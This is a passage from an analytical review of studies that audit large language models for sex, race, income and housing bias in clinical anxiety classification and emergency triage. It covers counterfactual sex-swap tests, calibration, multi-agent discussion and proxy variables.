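The Cincinnati filter may have removed more clinical information than the neutral pronouns did. Rare words are not necessarily important, and "She worries about everything", which contains mostly common words, could score lower than a sentence about an eye condition. After filtering, the most influential words for anxiety cases included "amblyopia", "asthma" and "eczema", although "anxiety" was still among the most frequent. Ive and colleagues see this as a sign that the model relied more on context and less on a few keywords, but it could also mean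 that the filter had deleted plain descriptions of worry.

### Were the diagnoses equal?

The error rates depend on the assumption that clinicians recorded anxiety equally well in girls and boys. *Recent Trends in the Incidence of Anxiety Diagnoses and Symptoms* cites a British check in which questionnaires confirmed 121 of 135 anxiety diagnoses recorded by family doctors. The number of anxious patients those doctors missed is unknown.

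Overdiagnosis of girls could create a gap like the one in Cincinnati. Suppose that 15 of every 100 girls with a recorded diagnosis did not have anxiety, and the classifier correctly left all 15 unflagged. Only 30 of its 45 apparent misses would then be real, so it would have missed 30 of 85 anxious girls, or 35%, about the same as the boys' rate. But this requires many wrong diagnoses in girls and none in boys, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

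Clinicians may instead be failing to record problems in boys. For *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm*, Edgcomb, Saha and colleagues (2026) had experts review 3,828 emergency visits by patients aged 6 to 17. A classifier that used only diagnostic codes and the stated reason for the visit ranked a visit involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm above one without them 90% of the time for girls but 82% for boys. Adding the rest of the record and an LLM's reading of the notes raised the figure to at least 90% in every demographic group.

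If anxiety codes have the same weakness, the boys who received a diagnosis in Cincinnati may have been the more obvious cases, whose notes described their anxiety clearly. The classifier would find them more easily than the girls, while boys with less obvious anxiety would be among the controls. Its false negative rate would then look lower for boys partly because their doctors had not diagnosed the difficult cases.

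## Emergency triage when only the patient's sex is changed

Nurses' triage levels, like clinicians' anxiety diagnoses, are imperfect reference labels. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) estimated how often nurses get the level wrong, using 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California from 2016 to 2020.

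The researchers compared the triage level each nurse chose with the care the patient later received. A level 3 patient counted as under-triaged if staff later had to give a lifesaving treatment or one of a list of critical drugs. A level 2 or 3 patient counted as over-triaged if staff used fewer than two kinds of resources. Clinicians who reviewed 200 records without seeing the software's classification agreed with it 96% of the time.

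By this standard, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3%. Under-triage was rare mainly because few patients are critically ill. Among patients who needed a critical intervention, nurses assigned only 65.9% to level 1 or 2.

After adjustment for vital signs, other illnesses and other characteristics, women had a 19% lower risk than men of being under-triaged by nurses. The risk was 18% higher for Black patients than for White patients, and 41% higher for Black men than for White women. It was highest among patients under 30.

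These comparisons depend on the care doctors gave. If doctors treat a woman's heart attack less aggressively than a man's, she may never get the intervention that would show her triage level was too low. The study therefore can't rule out that some women were both under-triaged and under-treated.

A counterfactual test that swaps only the patient's sex avoids this problem, because it needs no correct answer.

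### The EQUITRIAGE audit

*MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of about 425,000 emergency department stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. For each stay, the database lists the patient's vital signs, pain level and reason for coming, along with the triage level the nurse chose. It contains no names. Johnson and colleagues warn that the records may contain biases from local data collection.

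Young and Matthews built their May 2026 audit from these records. They selected 9,368 cases, balanced across the five ESI levels and eight kinds of complaint, and turned each into a short description with an invented first name that matched the patient's sex and race. For 9,346 cases, they also wrote a second version in which the patient was the opposite sex. The other 22 involved conditions such as pregnancy or prostate disease, for which changing the patient's sex would make no sense.

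In one pair of cases, "Keisha, 59-year-old female" and "DeShawn, 59-year-old male" both have abdominal pain and are breathing fast, with identical vital signs and pain levels. Five models rated every case under four prompts, which produced 374,275 usable answers.

The table shows the results for the standard prompt, which asked only for an ESI level and a brief reason. The middle columns show the number of pairs per 1,000, calculated from the published flip rates and ratios.

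| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Female-to-male ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 82 | 38 | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 67 | 50 | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 52 | 47 | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 61 | 66 | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 210 | 228 | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) |

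The female-to-male under-triage ratio is the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level divided by the number in which the man did. A ratio of 1 means this happened equally often to both sexes. Nemotron changed its answer in 438 of every 1,000 pairs, but it gave the man the less urgent level only slightly more often than the woman. DeepSeek changed its answer in only 120 of every 1,000 pairs, but it gave the woman the less urgent level in more than two-thirds of those.

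The tendency to rate women as less urgent than men was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek gave the less urgent level to the woman in 91 chest pain pairs and to the man in 10. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83. Its ratio also rose with age, from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those aged 65 or over.

### How many flips were random?

Some flips are random, even at the setting meant to make an LLM's answers repeatable. Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to random variation, and all five models exceeded that threshold. They also sent Gemini the same 500 descriptions twice. Only 2 of 499 usable pairs (0.4%) got different triage levels, so most of Gemini's flips were probably not random. They did not repeat this check with the other four models.

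Another of their prompts, however, provides a similar check for all five. In the "blind" condition, they deleted the line with the patient's name, age and sex and replaced any remaining "he" or "she" with "they". The two versions of a case then become identical, as their printed example shows, so any flip means that the model gave different answers to the same text.

| Model | Flip rate when name and sex differ | Flip rate when the texts are identical |
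|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, changing the patient's name and sex produced no more flips than changing nothing, so their flip rates are poor evidence that they react to sex. The comparison isn't exact, because the identical texts also lack the patient's age, which may make a model less consistent. Sending the full descriptions twice to every model would remove this difference.

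The ratios are more robust, because random flips should go against women and men equally often. With DeepSeek, the woman lost out in 44 more pairs per 1,000 than the man did, a difference far too large to be chance. Random flips may make its response to sex look less one-sided than it is. If about 38 flips in each direction were random, nearly all the rest went against women.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) covers other patient characteristics but not sex. Before the audit, the researchers checked for random variation by running ten models five times each on the same 352 children's cases. They excluded one model because it gave the same triage level all five times in only 3.7% of cases.

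### Why calibration missed the bias

Young and Matthews also checked whether women and men placed at the same ESI level had actually been admitted to hospital at the same rate, counting transfers and deaths as admissions. Of the patients DeepSeek placed at level 2, 58% of women and 57% of men had been admitted. At level 3, the figure was 43% for both. DeepSeek's largest gap at any level was 1.3 percentage points, which tied with Gemini's for the smallest of the five models, although DeepSeek had the strongest bias against women in the paired test.

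To see how this can happen, suppose a model places 500 women at level 2, of whom 58% need admission, and 300 at level 3, of whom 43% do. It then wrongly moves 44 women from level 2 to level 3. These are probably borderline cases, so suppose half need admission.

| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Women at level 2 | 500 | 456 |
| Level 2 women who need admission | 290 (58.0%) | 268 (58.8%) |
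| Women at level 3 | 300 | 344 |
| Level 3 women who need admission | 129 (43.0%) | 151 (43.9%) |

Admission rates change by less than one point, well within the 3-point gap Young and Matthews set as acceptable. Yet 22 women who need a hospital bed now wait longer. A hospital that checked only calibration would conclude the model treated women and men alike.

### Removing the patient's details

The most obvious remedy is to withhold the patient's sex. Removing name, age and sex cut Gemini's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%. But this also made the two texts identical, so the low rate shows only that Gemini is consistent when given the same text twice. It doesn't show that Gemini would treat real women and men equally without those details, since a medication list or a complaint may still reveal a patient's sex.

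The drawback is easier to measure. The table shows how well each model agreed with the nurses' levels under the four prompts, using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Model | Standard prompt | Told to ignore demographics | Name, age and sex removed | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
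| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.598 | 0.601 | 0.584 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.535 | 0.510 | 0.446 | 0.359 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.496 | 0.431 | 0.456 | 0.366 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.458 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.268 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.436 | 0.372 | 0.208 | −0.017 |

Removing the patient's details only slightly reduced Gemini's agreement with the nurses, but it cut Nemotron's by more than half. Some of this loss probably comes from removing age, which matters in triage because chest pain, for example, is more worrying at 75 than at 25.

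When Young and Matthews removed only the name and sex from the cases they gave to Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini's ratio was 0.95, close to even, but DeepSeek's was 1.25. DeepSeek's ratio had been 1.00 when age was removed as well. They concluded that age, alone or together with the clinical details, accounted for the remaining bias.

However, the two DeepSeek figures come from different comparisons. The 1.00 comes from comparing two identical texts, so that result was almost inevitable. The 1.25 comes from comparing the shortened text with the original, which still gave the patient's name and sex. The remaining difference may therefore reflect DeepSeek's bias in reading the original, and it doesn't show that age was responsible.

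The researchers also changed the name and the sex separately. For DeepSeek, changing only the sex gave a ratio of 1.57, while changing only the name, to another of the same sex and race, gave 1.02. The word "female" was evidently enough to lower the urgency. For Gemini, neither change alone produced a bias against women, and the researchers suggest that the bias arises only when name and sex change together. The Gemini result is less certain because they ran these extra tests through a different online service from the one used for the main test. Gemini's flip rate in the extra tests was 18 to 19% whatever they changed, so the switch of service may have caused many of the flips.

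Telling the models to ignore demographics had mixed results. It lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 without reducing agreement, but left DeepSeek's almost unchanged at 2.12. The flip rates of Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano rose to 34.3% and 38.1%. The instruction may have made the patient's sex more salient to these two models, as Young and Matthews suggest, or made their answers less stable.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning made every model agree less with the nurses. Gemini did worst, placing 93% of patients at level 1. The flip rates of the other four models rose to between 46.9% and 63.9%. Young and Matthews think the models listed risk factors and treated each one as another reason for urgency. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may also have cut off some longer chains of reasoning before the model reached a final level. The audit tested only one such prompt, and a prompt that guided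 the model through the ESI's questions might work better.

### The same symptoms, a different diagnosis

A model might also rate a woman as less urgent because it diagnoses her with a different illness than it would a man with the same symptoms. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested this with a single description of symptoms that suggest raised pressure inside the skull: two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and seeing spots. Wong changed only the patient's age and sex, included one version that gave no sex, and ran each version 30 times on each of three models, for a total of 630 runs. The table shows how often each model sent the patient to the emergency room.

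| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Man, 65 | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |

At age 25, all three models referred far fewer women than men to the emergency room, usually advising a doctor's appointment instead. By age 65, the gap had disappeared. Young and Matthews found the opposite age pattern in an earlier Gemini model, which tended to disadvantage older women across many complaints.

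The models' diagnoses may explain the difference. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), which is raised pressure in the skull without a known cause, is five to nine times more common in women than in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Gemini named it in every run for women aged 25 and 38, but in only 77% of runs for men aged 25 and 27% for men aged 38. Wong argues that the models diagnose IIH in young women and treat it as a matter for an outpatient clinic, while for men they give more weight to the possibility of a tumour.

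The diagnosis probably explains only part of the gap. Claude named IIH in every run for 25-year-olds of both sexes, but for the men it nearly always mentioned a possible mass too. Gemini mentioned a mass in 87% of its diagnoses for young women but sent none of them to the emergency room. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a mass in 10 of 30 runs for 25-year-old men but referred the patient in 20. The models may have reacted to sex in ways their stated diagnoses do not show.

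The exact rates may not hold for other symptoms or wordings. The study also had no clinicians for comparison, so it can't establish which referral rate was right. Many of the "doctor's appointment" answers for women called for prompt or urgent evaluation, but the three permitted options (emergency room, appointment or self-care) did not separate urgent appointments from routine ones.

### A model trained to copy nurses

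The models in these two studies had no special training for triage. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) instead trained an LLM to reproduce the decisions of nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital in France. If the nurses rated women as less urgent, a model that reproduced their decisions well should do the same.

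The researchers used 144,888 adult visits from 2016 to 2021, half for training and half for testing. The trained model agreed with the nurses at a weighted kappa of 0.72, within the range that other studies report between human experts. A second LLM then rewrote each test record for the opposite sex. Two reviewers, one of them an emergency physician, checked 500 of the French rewrites. They found a few incomplete changes but no altered or invented clinical facts.

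Swapping the patient's sex changed the triage level the model assigned in 8.4% of the French records. Pairs in which the woman's version was rated less urgent outnumbered those in which the man's was by 1.1 per 100 pairs. When the researchers repeated the method with Boston records, the level changed in 28.2% of cases and the net difference was 2.2 per 100.

Young and Matthews describe the bias in their own audit as much larger than in Bordeaux, but they compare a ratio with a percentage. They also quote the French figure as 2.1%, which matches the sum of the results for men rewritten as women (1.3) and women rewritten as men (0.8). The Bordeaux researchers average these two results because both measure the same difference. On the same scale, DeepSeek's net difference was 4.4 per 100 and Gemini's was 1.7. DeepSeek's bias was about four times as large as the French model's, and Gemini's was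 only slightly larger than the French model's.

The French model's bias also depended on the sex of the triage nurse, which the model had access to. The difference between the two versions appeared mainly in records from female nurses and was close to zero in those from male nurses. Guerra-Adames and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a real pattern in the records, because a random quirk would probably not vary with the nurse's sex. They don't claim to know why the pattern exists. Male nurses handled only about a fifth of the patients, so the estimates for them are less precise.

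The researchers also trained a new model on the Boston records after replacing gendered words with neutral ones and deleting the sex field. The original model had rated men an average of 0.033 levels more urgent than women. The new model's gap was 0.0005 levels, and its agreement with the nurses rose from 0.603 to 0.627. Unlike the blind prompt in the Boston audit, this method kept the patient's age, which may be why it did not reduce accuracy. The researchers have not tried it on the French records.

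These effects are small. In France, the woman's version was rated on average 0.011 levels less urgent on a five-level scale. Guerra-Adames and colleagues calculate that such a difference would affect about 110,000 visits by women a year if it applied to every emergency department in the country, but they advise giving that figure little weight. Their model learned from written records, while a nurse also sees how ill the patient looks. They propose testing whether nurses have this bias by asking clinicians to triage original and sex-swapped notes without knowing the patient's real sex.

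### When a different answer may be right

All three studies face the objection that sex is sometimes medically relevant. Lower abdominal pain can mean an ectopic pregnancy in a 25-year-old woman but not in a man. A model that gave the woman a more urgent level would be using her sex properly, yet a counterfactual test would count its answer as a flip.

Chest pain, where DeepSeek's bias was strongest, is harder to judge. *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments* (2026) covers 64,404 patients in Western Australia. Nurses gave women less urgent triage levels than men, even among patients with similar characteristics. But men were more likely to die or receive a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a related emergency) within 30 days. Among similar patients who had one of those outcomes, the researchers found no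 significant difference in triage between the sexes.

On this evidence, the nurses may have been right to worry somewhat more about men, and the findings of Sax and colleagues also support this. If men are more likely to need critical care than women at the same triage level, a model that ignores sex could under-triage men.

Guerra-Adames and colleagues reply that their test compares two versions of the same case, so the result can't come from the men in the sample being sicker. They are right, but this only partly answers the objection, because two patients with identical notes can still have different risks if the illness is more common in one sex. Nurses may have learned this from experience. The paired test shows that the model uses the patient's sex, but it doesn't show whether the model should use it.

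Wong has a stronger reply for the headache case. IIH is a reasonable diagnosis for a young woman with those symptoms, but it can cause permanent loss of sight, so she needs urgent assessment whether she has IIH or a tumour. A difference in the likely diagnosis doesn't justify a difference in urgency if both illnesses are dangerous. Similarly, a woman with chest pain has a lower average risk of a heart attack, but that risk may still be high enough to put her at level 2.

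Aljohani and colleagues call any change in the answer "counterfactual sensitivity" and reserve "potential bias" for changes that have no clinical justification. Whether a patient's sex justifies a different answer depends on the complaint, so a single flip rate for all complaints is hard to interpret. Medical relevance can't justify every flip, though. Nemotron gave different triage levels to identical texts more than half the time, which makes it unsafe for patients of either sex.

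An outcome-based test could show which of the remaining differences are errors. Researchers could take chest pain patients who turned out to have had a heart attack and compare how often a model had placed the women and the men at level 3 or below. This test would still miss women whose heart attacks nobody diagnosed. Young and Matthews linked their cases to hospital admissions, but only to check calibration.

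## Emergency triage when race, income or housing is changed

LLMs also change their triage advice when researchers alter a patient's race, income or housing but keep the symptoms the same. In most tests, models tended to rate Black and homeless patients as more urgent than other patients with the same symptoms. The changes are usually small, and a few models showed none that researchers could distinguish from chance. Sax and colleagues found that nurses, by contrast, under-triaged Black patients more often than White patients.

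### Thirty-two versions of each patient

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, published a test of LLMs in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's background, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations about triage, tests, treatment and mental health. Half the cases were real and half synthetic, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*.

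The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often when the text described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ (lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and related identities). *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that some LGBTQIA+ groups got mental health recommendations six to seven times as often as other groups. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients.

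An earlier, smaller version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail about the size of these effects. It used 500 synthetic cases, with 23 patient groups and an unlabelled control version of each case. The researchers put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each group's average was from the control's. The table shows the average distance in percentage points.

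| Question | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the case urgent? | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Which tests does the patient need? | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Should the patient go home, to a ward or to intensive care? | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Does the patient need a mental health assessment? | 2.2 | 25.0 |

These averages ignore direction, so random variation would push them above zero even in a model that treated everyone alike. The low figures for triage are therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment on their own. When the researchers combined the nine models and kept the direction of each difference, Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients got about 1.5 to 1.8 more "urgent" ratings per 100 cases. For mental health, the increase was as high as 32 per 100.

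One case describes a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment if the patient was gay, bisexual or transgender, but not if the text gave no identity. Two physicians saw no reason for one. But the same thing happened when the text described the patient as heterosexual, in this case and in three of the preprint's four other examples. Some of the effect may therefore come from mentioning sexuality at all, which could lead a model to treat it as relevant.

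The researchers also questioned GPT-4o about 40 such recommendations. It had explicitly cited the patient's identity in 30 of them, and it withdrew 20 of those. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced the bias in 67% of cases, the same proportion. This reduction would be hard to reproduce in a hospital, where a clinician sees only one version of the patient and doesn't know which recommendations to question.

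### How extra care can do harm

Nurses under-triage Black patients more often. A model that gives Black patients more urgent levels because of the race label is a poor correction for this, since it doesn't pick out the patients whom nurses have missed. A Black patient with a sprained ankle could move up the queue while another with an early heart attack stays at level 3. Patients of other races who are just as ill would wait longer.

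Omar and colleagues warn that unneeded mental health referrals can lead to misdiagnosis, stigmatize patients and reduce their trust in the people treating them. In another of the preprint's examples, a 70-year-old with a history of high blood pressure has severe chest pain spreading to the back, which can mean a tear in the aorta. At least five models added a mental health assessment if the patient was Black, homeless or transgender. Staff who saw that advice might look for anxiety first.

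Some of the extra care may be justified. Omar and colleagues accept that depression is more common among homeless and LGBTQIA+ people, but they doubt that this explains increases as large as those they found. A homeless patient with pneumonia may also have nowhere safe to recover, which is a fair reason to admit them even if it doesn't make the pneumonia more urgent.

For scans, the opposite error is more worrying. A low-income patient who isn't scanned could have a serious condition that goes undetected, while a high-income patient with the same symptoms may get an unnecessary scan.

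The direction of bias can also vary within one model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of three Chinese LLMs, found that Qwen recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients but suggested that women needed less pain medication.

### Combinations of sex and race

Tests that change one characteristic at a time can miss effects that appear only when characteristics are combined. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) took cases from 205 patients in the public part of the Boston emergency database. They gave seven models 12 versions of each case, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. The table shows the average ESI level from two of the models. A lower number is more urgent.

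| Race | GPT-4o-mini, men | GPT-4o-mini, women | Claude 3 Sonnet, men | Claude 3 Sonnet, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.05 | 2.75 | 3.10 | 3.00 |
| Asian | 2.77 | 2.71 | 3.10 | 2.64 |
| Black | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.71 | 2.52 |
| Hispanic | 2.85 | 2.80 | 2.93 | 2.55 |
| American Indian | 2.75 | 2.69 | 3.00 | 2.79 |
| Native Hawaiian | 2.55 | 2.38 | 2.86 | 2.60 |

GPT-4o-mini rated White women about 0.3 levels more urgent than White men, but rated Black women and Black men the same. With Claude 3 Sonnet, the gap between the sexes was widest among Asian patients, at 0.45 levels, and was 0.1 among White patients. Averaging across races gives a gap of 0.11 levels for GPT-4o-mini and 0.27 for Claude, which hides how much the gap varies by race.

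All three models with a significant sex difference rated women as more urgent than men. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash rated women as less urgent on records from the same hospital, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

Lee and colleagues describe the bias as more uniform than their results show. They write that every model gave White men the lowest priority, but in their table only three of the seven did, and one of those three gave Asian men the same priority. They also write that every model showed a significant bias, but Gemini-2.0-Flash and o3-mini showed none after correction for multiple tests.

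Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4o-mini's widest gap, between White men and Native Hawaiian women, from 0.66 levels to 0.23. But GPT-4o then showed a significant difference between combinations of sex and race that it had not shown before. Young and Matthews had worse results with a similar prompt, so it isn't a dependable remedy. Lee and colleagues suspect that safety training accidentally produced these preferences, but they did not test this.

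### Which way the errors go

In an October 2026 audit of open models, Aljohani and colleagues added one line of background to each of 352 children's emergency cases and compared each model's answer with its answer to the original case. They prompted the models to ignore details such as race, insurance and housing. They counted changes to a less urgent level separately from changes to a more urgent one. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model.

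| Added line | Moved to a less urgent level | Moved to a more urgent level | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 18.8% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% | 18.2% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% | 16.2% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 15.9% |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 19.0% |

The model nearly always lowered the urgency for children with stable housing and usually raised it for homeless children, an effect that the last column alone does not show. Adding either race label sometimes raised the urgency and sometimes lowered it, and the "White" label changed the model's answers almost as often as the "Black" one. Comparing only the "Black" version with the unlabelled case would therefore have made most of this instability look like racial bias.

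Larger and more specialised models were often less stable. MedGemma-27B-Text-IT, which Google built for medical text, changed its triage level in 72% of cases after a line about race or language, and by more than one level in 55%. GPT-OSS-120B changed its level in 53%.

The most stable model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained further on triage cases, changed its triage level in fewer than 5% of cases. When the extra line said that the child was having a seizure, the model moved every case to a more urgent level, so it had not simply learned to ignore added text. But its training labels came largely from nurses, and it may have learned their biases in forms that adding a line can't reveal.

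### What remains after deleting race

A hospital could delete race from a patient's record, but other details may still indicate it. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 such details on GPT-4o-mini, using 220 public records from Boston. The details included insurance, language, employment, living situation, time in jail and distance from the hospital. Each had a favourable and an unfavourable version. For insurance, the patient either had comprehensive private cover or was uninsured and had delayed care because of the cost.

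The two versions led to significantly different average triage levels for three-quarters of the details. Some details moved the level in the same direction in both versions, as if the model responded more to the topic than to what the sentence said about it.

Arrival by ambulance can act as a proxy for race. The model rated patients as more urgent if they arrived by ambulance, and in the Boston records, White patients were more likely to do so than Black patients at the same triage level. Suppose that 40% of White patients and 25% of Black patients at one level arrive by ambulance, and that this leads the model to move 10% of those arrivals up a level. It would then move up 4% of all White patients and 2.5% of all Black patients at that level, even if its input does not include race.

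Deleting the race label could widen a racial gap in urgency ratings. In several of these tests, a "Black" label raised the patient's rating, while arrival by ambulance makes White patients' ratings higher on average. If the two effects partly cancel out, a hospital that removes only the label will leave the ambulance effect uncorrected.

Every prompt in Zhang stated the patient's race, so the experiment shows that other details affect triage, but not how much racial inequality would remain without the label. A hospital that deleted every possible proxy for race would also lose medical information it needs, such as a patient's fear of a violent partner or the frequent fatigue mentioned in the sentence about night shifts.

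### Teams that agree on a biased answer

Some developers have several LLMs discuss a case, hoping that discussion will correct individual mistakes. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested how this discussion affects bias. In each team, five copies of one model rated a case separately, then revised their answers twice after seeing some of the others'. A final step produced one decision from their answers. The researchers used 120 real cases from Boston and changed only the stated race. They tested five models with four patterns of which copies saw which answers, and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

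In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams rated the Black versions as more urgent on average, and the other three runs showed no difference. The average gap in each combination was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 ESI levels. In one typical combination, the Black version got the more urgent level in 23 of 360 pairs and the White version in 6.

The 60 runs all used the same cases, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 independent tests. Still, the direction was the same for all five models. Nearly all the combinations also rated Hispanic and Asian versions more urgent than White ones.

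Discussion made little difference overall. Averaged across the 20 combinations, the gap was 0.044 levels both in the copies' first answers and in the teams' decisions, though it grew in some combinations and shrank in others. In one case where it grew, three of the five copies first rated the Black version a full level more urgent than the White version, and the other two gave both versions the same level. After seeing the other copies' answers, those two joined the majority, and the average gap rose from 0.6 levels to 1. If only two copies had rated the two versions differently, the majority might have erased the gap instead.

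Testing each model alone can therefore misestimate a team's bias. Here it would still have detected the racial gap, because every model favoured the Black version when it answered alone. The gap is easier to miss if an auditor reads only one version of each case, since either answer may look reasonable and the whole team agrees on it. Comparing accuracy would not reveal the gap either, because accuracy was about the same for both versions. In a further test that asked for explanations, none of the 1,983 explanations given with diverging decisions mentioned race.

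Wang and colleagues also report a sex bias that testing the model alone would have missed. Qwen3's first answers showed no gap between men and women in imaging advice, but in the first round of one type of discussion, its advice shifted in ten cases, each time in favour of men. The teams' final decisions showed no sex bias, so this shift would not have affected a patient.

Adding a fairness instruction to the final step, or hiding race from it, changed the racial gap by at most about 0.02 levels, because the copies' ratings already reflected race. Adding a warning about bias to every copy widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race before the first answer necessarily eliminated the gap, because the two texts became identical, but this leaves in the proxies that Zhang studied.

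### A test that found no race or sex effect

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool in January 2026, days after its release. The tool under-triaged about half of clear emergencies. The researchers wrote 60 case descriptions and sent the tool 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message contained a misleading remark, such as false reassurance.

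| Change to the message | Outcome | Before | After | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White to Black | Urgent case under-triaged | 14.3% | 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) |
| Man to woman | Urgent case under-triaged | 14.3% | 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) |
| White to Black | Advice shifted in a borderline case | 9.6% | 7.1% | 0.61 (0.27–1.36) |
| Man to woman | Advice shifted in a borderline case | 7.5% | 9.2% | 1.38 (0.63–3.06) |
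| Misleading remark added | Advice shifted in a borderline case | 3.3% | 13.3% | 11.69 (3.74–36.57) |

Neither race nor sex had a significant effect. In their reply to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the tool as resistant to the biases that others had documented in general-purpose LLMs. The test was able to detect the large effect of misleading remarks, so race and sex probably mattered much less than those remarks in borderline cases.

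The result for under-triage is far less reassuring, because the confidence interval runs from about half the odds to more than seven times the odds. The test therefore can't rule out a serious bias against Black patients or women. One asthma scenario produced 28 of the 35 under-triaged answers. The tool got that scenario wrong in 28 of 32 attempts, regardless of the patient's race or sex, which left little room for either to affect the result. A test of this size would not detect a gap as small as those in *Disparity Laundering*. The researchers also did not state the race of White patients, so they could not separate the effect of the word "Black" from the effect of mentioning race at all.

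ChatGPT Health ran on a newer model than most of the other tests used. It reasons before it answers, as does o3-mini, which also showed no significant bias. Reasoning models may be less sensitive to labels, but GPT-OSS-120B, another reasoning model, was among the least stable in the audit of children's cases.

### From a label to a real patient

Whether these results predict unequal care depends partly on what the tool reads. If a hospital's software copies race from the record into every prompt, as Zhang's template did, a test that changes that label closely matches real use. Patients describing a headache to a chatbot will seldom mention race or income, so labels matter less there than language, spelling and other clues. Aljohani and colleagues acknowledge that real notes may express a patient's background more subtly than the lines they added.

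Real patients also differ in more than the label. Suppose the word "Black" moves 2 in every 100 Black patients to a more urgent level, but differences in their notes and in how they arrive move another 5 to a less urgent one. A test that changes only the label would show the model over-triaging Black patients, even though the net effect in the hospital would be to move 3 in every 100 to a less urgent level. The next section covers research on stigmatizing words in medical records, including a comparison with real outcomes that found no consistent effect of race.

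A label effect is therefore good evidence that a model uses a detail it should ignore, but it doesn't reliably show which patients will get worse care. A hospital could investigate both by running its tool on past triage records, exactly as it would in daily use, and comparing the results with what happened to the patients. Running the records again without the race field would show how much of any gap in under-triage came from the label.

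## Stigmatizing words in the medical record

Even if a hospital keeps race, income and housing out of a model's input, the clinicians' notes it processes still contain opinions. A doctor who doubts a patient may write that the patient "claims" to be in pain. Later staff see that word, and any software that summarises the record or ranks patients by urgency processes it too. In experiments, such wording led LLMs to recommend less treatment, and some added details moved seriously ill patients down the queue. Clinicians also write this way about some groups more than others, so the words can act as a proxy for group membership.

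### How doubt and blame enter the notes

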